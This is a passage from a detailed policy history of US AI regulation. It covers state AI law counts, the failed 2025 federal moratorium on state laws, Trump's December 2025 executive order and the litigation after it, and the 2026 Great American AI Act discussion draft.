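States enacted one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to *Policy and Governance* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes the longest-running count used here. HAI counted 150 for 2025 in its 2026 report, including 20 in California, 12 in Texas and 10 in New York. It counts any law whose text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence," so the count covers laws that mention it only briefly and might miss laws on "automated decisions."

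Few of these laws resemble the one that forecasters expected from Congress. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives a separate count of 144 laws for that year. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only 28 put requirements on private companies, mostly in a single industry or for a single use. States still enacted a much larger share of their AI bills than Congress did. MultiState's figures imply that states enacted about 16% of the AI bills introduced in 2024 and 12% of those in 2025, while none of the more than 150 federal AI bills on the Brennan Center's list for the 118th Congress became law. The two lists use different criteria, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

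### Why states could act

The US Senate's 60-vote rule is the most obvious difference between Congress and California's legislature, where SB 53 needed only a simple majority in each chamber. But a three-fifths requirement would not have stopped either California bill. SB 1047 received 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, exactly three-fifths, and 30 in the 40-member Senate, or three-quarters. SB 53 passed by similar or larger margins. Democrats held enough seats in both chambers to reach three-fifths without any Republican votes.

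Party control therefore explains more than the voting rule does. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado all had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers when they passed their laws. Democrats lost control of the US House in January 2023, before serious debate about AI began. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress from 2025, but they were more interested in limiting state rules than in writing federal ones.

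State legislative calendars also force decisions. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one regular session every two years, and most other states finish by July. California's legislature sits for longer but has a fixed end date, after which the governor has about a month to sign or veto bills. SB 1047 went from introduction to final passage in less than seven months, and SB 53 in just over eight. Schumer's working group took eight months from its first forum to publish a roadmap, which contained no bill text. Bills can also fail because a session is short, as Fiefia found in Utah, but in most states sponsors can try again within a year.

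Finally, supporters and opponents of a state bill have only one executive to persuade, the governor. After the companies opposing SB 1047 lost in both chambers of California's legislature, they needed only Newsom's veto to stop it. An override would have required two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had passed the Assembly with six votes fewer than that. In New York, Hochul obtained a rewrite in exchange for her signature. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that the people who "occupy a choke point in politics" were the ones the White House could intimidate.

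## The ten-year ban on state AI laws and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. They put this moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts, and the House passed the bill. At the end of June a weaker version of the moratorium seemed likely to get through the Senate too. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, although the contest had been close to even two days earlier.

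### What the House passed

*House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Republican committee staff published the proposal on Sunday, May 11. The chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had scheduled a markup for that Tuesday. Sullivan's *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025) reports that the House passed the whole bill by 215–214 on May 22. Members therefore had eleven days to consider the moratorium before voting.

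The moratorium was one subsection of a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the text. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. An automated decision system was any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. A program that ranks job applicants would have been covered, even if it used ordinary statistics.

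The ban exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, for instance by speeding up permits. The drafters probably meant to protect general laws, such as consumer protection statutes, that treat AI like any other product. But they joined the conditions with "and," so, read literally, the main purpose of such a law also had to be making AI easier to deploy. Otherwise, state officials would have had to argue that the law did not regulate AI in the first place.

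California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on civil penalties, so the House ban would have made them unenforceable, along with Colorado's AI Act. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Maria Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, listed less obvious laws that even a later, milder version would have blocked. They included bans on rent-setting software and laws letting consumers in 17 states opt out of automated profiling. Her claim that it would also block old robocall laws, such as one Arkansas passed in 1981, is more doubtful, because an automatic dialer does not obviously make recommendations.

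### Why the backers chose the budget bill

An ordinary bill to override state laws would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, while a reconciliation bill needed none. Republicans who disliked the moratorium also had to vote against Trump's main domestic bill to stop it in the House. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill, regretted it, and later celebrated the moratorium's removal. Alix Fraser of Issue One, a group that opposed the ban, told Axios that the budget package was "the best possibility for something this bad to get through" (*New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*).

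The drawback was the Byrd rule's budget test. The House had put its ban next to funding for the Commerce Department's computers, but that funding had nothing to do with whether a state enforced its AI laws. Even Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favored the ban, was unsure in May that it could survive Senate procedure, Fortune (2025) reported.

### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

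Ted Cruz, now chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a rewritten version on June 5. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service to areas that lack it. The budget bill would add $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that Cruz expected the House's version to break the Byrd rule. A condition on a grant is more likely to comply with the rule, which allows the necessary terms of federal spending.

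This raised the question of which money a state would lose. The new $500 million averaged about $10 million per state, which a state could easily turn down, but the existing program averaged about $850 million per state, which it could hardly refuse.

The Senate Parliamentarian cleared the provision, then reopened her review. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she accepted it only if the conditions applied to the new $500 million. Cruz declared the issue settled, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* his staff described the program as optional.

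Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the text still didn't match that description. One clause let the Commerce Department take back funds from any state that broke the moratorium, and LawAI concluded that this clause covered all the BEAD money. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) also pointed out that the provision barred participating states from enforcing AI laws without making loss of the grant the only penalty. Courts had let airlines sue under similar wording in a 1978 deregulation law, so AI companies could probably have sued to block state laws directly. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about the $42.45 billion on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

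If Cruz was right, the provision would have done little about the problem it was meant to solve, because California could have declined its share of the money and kept all its AI laws. If his critics were right, it was close to the national ban that the House had passed. Business groups kept calling it a moratorium, which suggests they expected it to do more than an optional grant would.

### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

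Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most important Republican opponent. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Axios (2025) reported on June 26 that she had privately offered Cruz a shorter moratorium with exemptions. A day later, her office said she would try to remove the provision. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise.

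| Version | Length | How it would have bound states | Laws it was meant to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Laws with criminal penalties; laws that ease the use of AI |
| Cruz's Senate text, June | 10 years | Condition on broadband money: $500 million according to Cruz, possibly all $42.45 billion | Generally applicable laws; laws that ease the use of AI |
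| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 29 | 5 years | The same condition | Also laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, voice or likeness, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The exception in the last row undid much of what Blackburn had won. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, which LawAI published that same evening, that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could well find that burden disproportionate. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection, and that companies would have a new ground to sue over many other laws. More than 130 organizations made a similar argument in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium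 Amendment*. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the exemptions closer to face value and called the deal a path forward.

Blackburn withdrew from the compromise on Monday night. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her explanation that the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Cantwell on an amendment to delete the whole section. She also filed text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), to replace the compromise with the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders in minors. Her text had little chance of surviving the Byrd rule, but it is good evidence of what she wanted in return for overriding the states.

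The Senate was then in a 27-hour "vote-a-rama," the series of rapid amendment votes that ends a reconciliation debate. After 4 a.m. on July 1, it adopted the Blackburn–Cantwell amendment. Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

### Why 99 to 1 hid a closer contest

Striking the provision took a simple majority, and a tie would have left it in. Four days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans as its strongest opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Together with all 47 Democrats, they had exactly the 51 votes needed, so the moratorium would have survived on a tie if Blackburn had supported it.

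This explains why Cruz negotiated with Blackburn and not with the others. He said afterward that the deal would have "passed easily" if she had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He was probably overconfident. News From The States expected Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against the ban as well, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to strike it. If both had held firm, along with every Democrat, Cruz would have lost 52–48 even with Blackburn's vote.

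Opponents also thought they had nearly lost. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote "it looked like the moratorium might have survived." The conservative activist Mike Davis said Google and Meta had the measure "in the bag" on Monday morning, according to The Dallas Express. Both men had campaigned against the ban and had reason to dramatize their win, but the Associated Press article *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) also described the ban as apparently on its way to passing.

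Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Republicans who had been ready to support the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting for it, because they would have gone on record siding with technology companies against their own governors and still lost. Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." He withdrew the compromise and voted to strike the provision himself. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole. That bill then passed 51–50 on the vice president's vote, so losing one more Republican vote over a side issue would have defeated it.

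### Who fought on each side

Most of the business lobby supported the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation backed it, as did the American Innovators Network, a group for startups. So did Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

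Many Republicans also opposed the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed the ban too, according to Cantwell's office.

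Child-safety groups and bereaved parents wrote to senators to object to the ban. One of the parents, Megan Garcia, is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The Writers Guild of America East and the Teamsters union also objected. Among groups worried about AI itself, Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress, and the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements for conservative viewers that would repeat past warnings from politicians, including Cruz, about AI "going rogue."

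Democrats were going to vote against the ban anyway, so the Republican opponents probably decided the outcome. Davis denounced "AI amnesty" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and asked listeners to call their senators. He also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Trump's aides were divided, and some worried that the ban would stop states from protecting children on social media.

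### The case for a pause, and the reply

The best argument for the moratorium starts from the cost of complying with many different state laws. A company that sells one AI model nationwide has to meet each state's rules, and much of the cost is the same regardless of the company's size, so large companies can absorb it but startups may not be able to. Rules written in Albany or Sacramento also affect customers in other states, which is a reason to leave them to Congress. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) makes this argument most strongly for frontier models. It also counts more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states, in the first four months of 2025, and notes that Congress had failed for years to pass a privacy law while state privacy laws multiplied. A pause would have given Congress time to do better on AI.

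Altman supported this view at a Senate hearing in May 2025, saying it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. He also said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." Two years earlier, he had proposed a federal license.

The number of bills overstates the burden, though, because most bills fail and, by MultiState's count, few of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 put requirements on private companies. The interstate argument is stronger, but it supports a narrower measure than the one Congress considered. An override limited to frontier models would have met R Street's main concern without touching state laws on rent-setting software or election deepfakes. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, complained in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* that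 nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. That problem also weakened the moratorium, whose reach depended on a definition of AI.

Opponents mainly replied that the states would give up their laws and get no federal rules in exchange. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called a freeze "without a serious replacement" a political nonstarter. Companies facing many state laws have a reason to accept a federal law, and a ten-year pause would have removed that reason before Congress had written one. Temporary bans can also become permanent, as the 1998 ban on internet access taxes did.

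### What the vote meant for a federal standard

The senators voted only on whether to delete one section of a budget bill, and the 99 who voted to delete it wanted different things. Cruz still wanted to override state laws. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on "a new federal framework" that protected consumers. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law, so she was open to preemption if federal protections came first.

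Blackburn's later conduct fits this. In December 2025 she proposed her own single national rulebook for AI (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By June 2026 she was negotiating with the White House to accept some preemption in exchange for its support on children's safety, age verification and protection against AI copies of performers (Axios, *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). Other senators opposed preemption more firmly. Cantwell cited the 99–1 vote in arguing against adding AI preemption to a children's safety bill, and Blumenthal said that preemption "should not be a part of it, period" (both in Broadband Breakfast, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*).

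The episode is stronger evidence about preemption without federal rules. Republicans controlled both chambers, needed no Democratic votes and had the industry's support, but they still could not keep their own senators united. Polls were little help to them. A June 2025 survey by Morning Consult and the industry group TechNet found that most Americans favored a national AI standard, but a Pew survey that April found that people worried the government would not regulate AI enough. Guthrie, whose committee had introduced the ban, said after the vote that "we're still gonna work it," and supporters tried to add the ban to the defense bill that winter.

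## The 2025 defense bill and Trump's order against state AI laws

Less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into another bill that Congress had to pass, the annual defense bill. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on November 19 that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump urged Congress that month to block state rules and suggested doing it in the defense bill. His AI adviser, David Sacks, led the push with the support of Republican congressional leaders, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Insurance Journal, 2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google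 and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

Unlike the summer's budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, so the sponsors could write a direct ban on state AI laws. But they would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

The version of the text that Sacks and his allies promoted would have halted new state rules that hold companies accountable for harm from AI products. Some other proposals would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Those came closer to answering the main objection from the summer, that states would give up their laws and get nothing in return, but members had only a few weeks to agree on the standards.

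On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that leaders were looking for another one. Members of the defense committees in both chambers had resisted it, and the House committee's chairman planned to publish the final bill two days later. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House wanted something that could work and still preserve states' rights, but that "both sides are kind of dug in." House leaders probably gave way because the members who write the defense bill have to finish it every year and have good reason to keep out unrelated disputes that could delay it. There was no vote on the provision to show how many members opposed it, so the episode is weaker evidence about support for preemption than the Senate vote in July.

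The White House had already drafted an alternative, an executive order that leaked on November 19 during the negotiations. Broadband Breakfast (2025) quoted a clause that would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." The same words appear in the order Trump signed three weeks later. The leak may have made it easier for reluctant Republicans to leave the matter to the president, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any votes.

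### What Trump ordered

In his order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty sets of state AI rules were hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some laws regulated conduct outside the state. The only law he singled out was Colorado's AI Act.

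| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a review of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce secretary | Issue a notice that makes states with onerous laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
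| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce review identifies onerous laws |
| All agencies | Consider requiring states to drop or suspend such laws in return for discretionary grants | None |
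| Trump's advisers on AI and on science | Draft a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI laws | None |

Much of this depended on the Commerce Department's review, which was to produce a list of onerous state laws. Officials needed the list to decide which states would lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90 days would start only when it was published. The list was also supposed to help the task force choose its targets. Trump did not define "onerous" and said only that the list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure category could include laws like California's SB 53, because a company could argue that having to publish a safety plan violates its right to free speech.

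The order's exemptions limited only what Trump's advisers could recommend to Congress. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and he left room to exempt other topics. The exemptions did not bar the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous.

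### Why the order could not cancel a state law

Under the US Constitution, laws passed by Congress, treaties, and the Constitution itself override conflicting state laws. A federal agency's regulation can too, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. A president's order to his own officials cannot override state law by itself. Trump acknowledged this limit by telling agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law."

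Some headlines wrongly said Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized them. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, made the same legal point days after the signing, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

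The administration therefore had to persuade a court to strike down a state law. LawAI expected the task force to rely on two theories, and both have weaknesses. One is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine courts derive from Congress's power over trade between states. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening interstate trade too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most pork sold in California comes from other states. After that decision, a company can't win just by showing that a state's rules raise its costs elsewhere.

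The other theory is that existing federal regulations already preempt state AI laws. This requires a state law to conflict with a federal rule, and there were few federal rules on AI. Congress had not written any broad ones, and Trump had repealed Biden's reporting requirement. Because the administration opposes federal AI rules, it has little basis for arguing that they preempt state laws.

### The lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

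Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reported that the task force had not yet filed any lawsuits, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department to identify laws to challenge.

The Justice Department went to court without that list. On April 24, it moved to join a lawsuit xAI had filed on April 9 over Colorado's AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first litigation against a state AI law.

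The Justice Department (2026) argued that the Colorado law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, instead of using either of the theories LawAI had expected. The law required companies to prevent their systems from disadvantaging people of a particular race or sex, even unintentionally, but let them use algorithms that discriminated in order to increase diversity. The department argued that a state may not do both. A ruling for the department on this ground would threaten other state laws on algorithmic discrimination, but not laws like SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks.

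No judge ruled on the argument. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because state legislators might soon replace the law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request for an injunction was pending. Governor Polis signed the weaker replacement on May 14. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning in court, although Polis had already wanted to change the law before Trump's order.

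The administration's side did worse in Minnesota, which had banned "nudification" technology, software that produces realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes this mainly to the lack of irreparable harm and to xAI's waiting about three months after the ban passed to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. xAI appealed the same day. The judge's reasons were mostly about timing and harm, so the ruling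 does little to settle whether such bans are constitutional.

Minnesota was a strange choice of target because Congress had passed its own law against AI-made intimate images a year earlier, with Trump's support, and nudification bans are popular with legislators in both parties. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a separate group to coordinate enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

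### The missing review and the broadband money

The Commerce Department, which had the most important task, missed its deadline. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 24 that the review of state laws, the broadband notice and the FTC's statement were all more than a month late. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that the review had still not appeared. The department does not appear to have published it by early December, and Broadband Breakfast did not mention it in a November 29 account of the year's federal moves against state laws. Without a published list, the FCC's deadline never started.

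The broadband threat was the part of the order most likely to hurt states. It applied to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid to build their networks. These funds came to about $21 billion, nearly half of the program. Cruz had tried to use the same program in the summer, but he was asking Congress to set the condition. Doris Matsui, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the program, argued that the administration could not add one on its own because Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI." She co-sponsored a bill to repeal Trump's order.

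At a June 30 hearing, Arielle Roth, who runs the program at the Commerce Department, told Matsui that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI notice. Roth promised guidance on the remaining money "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency said it would spend some of the money on connecting homes and businesses that last year's bidding had left out, but that further guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. By the end of that month, six senators from both parties, including two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, had signed a letter pressing for the guidance, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

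The delay therefore affected every state with money left over, whether or not it had strict AI laws. California, which has passed more AI laws than any other state, accepted its broadband funding in November 2026. It disputed some federal conditions, but Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the dispute was about the state's rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve every customer.

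Even an unresolved threat can discourage a legislature, because lawmakers cannot know the consequences of passing a new law. But the White House seems to have had more effect by contacting Republican legislators directly about specific bills, as it did in Utah and Florida. Axios described this approach as an ad hoc, "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. However, Brennen counted slightly fewer new state laws by July than a year earlier.

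### The FTC's argument about truthful outputs

On July 1, nearly four months late, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. It enforces a federal law against deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts its model's answers to serve an ideological goal. On this reasoning, a company can't obey both the FTC and a state law that requires such distortion, so the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this implied preemption because Congress never expressly said it was overriding state law.

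The argument works only if a state law requires inaccurate answers. The commission's example was Colorado's AI Act, but a company could often have met that law's duty of care by testing its system or leaving out irrelevant data, without reducing accuracy. Colorado had also replaced the law seven weeks earlier, so the rules at the center of the proposal were already gone, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

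EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the commission could not override state laws that Congress had left in place, and added that the proposed policy statement would violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate. Even a final statement would have limited force, because agencies use policy statements to explain how they read the law, and courts decide preemption for themselves. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

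### The March 2026 proposal to Congress

The White House published its legislative recommendation on March 20, 2026, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" in favor of a "minimally burdensome national standard." According to CFO Dive, federal law would govern how companies develop and test AI and would override state rules that reach across state lines. In keeping with the order, the White House also included proposals on protecting children, communities and creators.

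Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It left Congress to settle the hardest questions, such as which burdens are undue and what companies would have to do under the national standard. Schumer's 2024 roadmap had the same weakness.

Many Democrats objected more to the proposal's terms than to the idea of a national standard. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a moderate who often works with Republicans, said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies and that preemption "only makes sense if federal law effectively replaces what states have built." Blackburn had taken a similar position after the July vote, so there was probably room for a deal if the White House accepted stricter federal rules. EPIC dismissed the framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

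Republicans were also divided. Shawn Helms, a lawyer at McDermott Will & Schulte, expected "some very conflicted Republicans," because some wanted uniform rules and others wanted to protect their states' authority. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), an Institute for Family Studies report, noted that the administration was defending its framework by citing "woke" laws in Democratic states, after two preemption attempts had failed in Congress. That argument was unlikely to win over the Democrats whose votes the bill would need.

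The lawyers CFO Dive interviewed that month thought Congress was very unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law in 2026, and one called the outlook "very bleak." They pointed to the midterm elections and said Congress had failed for years to agree on a privacy law for similar reasons. House Republicans said in April that they would work on AI after their data privacy bills, and members of both parties later wrote AI bills, but as the lawyers had expected, none of the AI bills had become law by early December.

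### Whether the order helped the case for a federal statute

The order strengthened the legal case for a statute by showing how little a president can do without one. Its weakest parts were weak because Congress had not acted, which left the task force with few federal rules to enforce against the states and the FTC stretching a general law on deception to cover AI models. A year after Trump signed the order, no court had struck down a state AI law on the administration's theories, and the Commerce Department had apparently not said which laws it objected to. Companies that want a single set of rules still need Congress, and now also face uncertainty over lawsuits and conditions that may not materialize.

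Trump's order probably had a small and mostly negative effect on the politics of preemption. It tied a national standard to the goal of regulating companies as lightly as possible, which made Democrats more suspicious of any bill that included preemption and gave Matsui and others something to campaign against. The rewriting of Colorado's law removed the example that supporters of preemption had cited most, which weakened their claim that state laws were an emergency. But the order kept the subject on the agenda after two defeats in Congress, and it led to a White House proposal that members could negotiate over. None of this was likely to decide the outcome by itself, because the Senate already lacked the votes for preemption before the order.

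The midterm elections changed the bargaining more than the order did. Broadband Breakfast reported that when Democrats take over the House in January 2027, the leading bill there will be one that its Democratic sponsor wants to turn into a federal minimum, which would let stricter state laws stand. Trump had asked for close to the opposite. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expected members to want heavy regulation but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono saw this as a chance for a light-touch compromise. Another stalemate is just as possible, because Democrats can now refuse a weak federal law and keep the state laws they already have.

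## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act of 2026

Republicans who tried to override state AI laws in 2025 offered the states little in exchange. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In exchange, developers of the most powerful models would face binding federal safety rules.

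Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so no committee could vote on this one. It still went further than Schumer's working group, which never published bill text. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined the release, so the draft had three backers from each party.

### What the June draft would have required

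Much of the section on frontier models resembled California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover models a company used only internally, including the risk that one would get around human oversight. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The revenue threshold and both deadlines are the same as in SB 53.

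The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per day, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. Under the draft, a company that ignored a rule for a year could owe $365 million.

The draft also required audits of the largest developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, would license private "independent verification organizations" to conduct them, twice a year according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The auditors would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check went beyond SB 53 and the Illinois law, because an auditor could report to the government that the framework itself was inadequate.

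CAISI would get a permanent legal basis and up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Two years earlier, Cruz had fought a bill to do the same for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Workers who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could get their jobs back, with double back pay.

Most of the draft's other provisions had little to do with frontier models. Employers would have to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and later check their accuracy. Another section would set up a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, which was the aim of the CREATE AI Act that died in 2024.

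McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that most companies that only use AI models would not face the frontier rules. The draft still proposed a broad AI law, because a developer's duties did not depend on how customers used its models. But it was much narrower than Colorado's original AI Act, which tried to regulate ordinary businesses as well.

### What states would have lost

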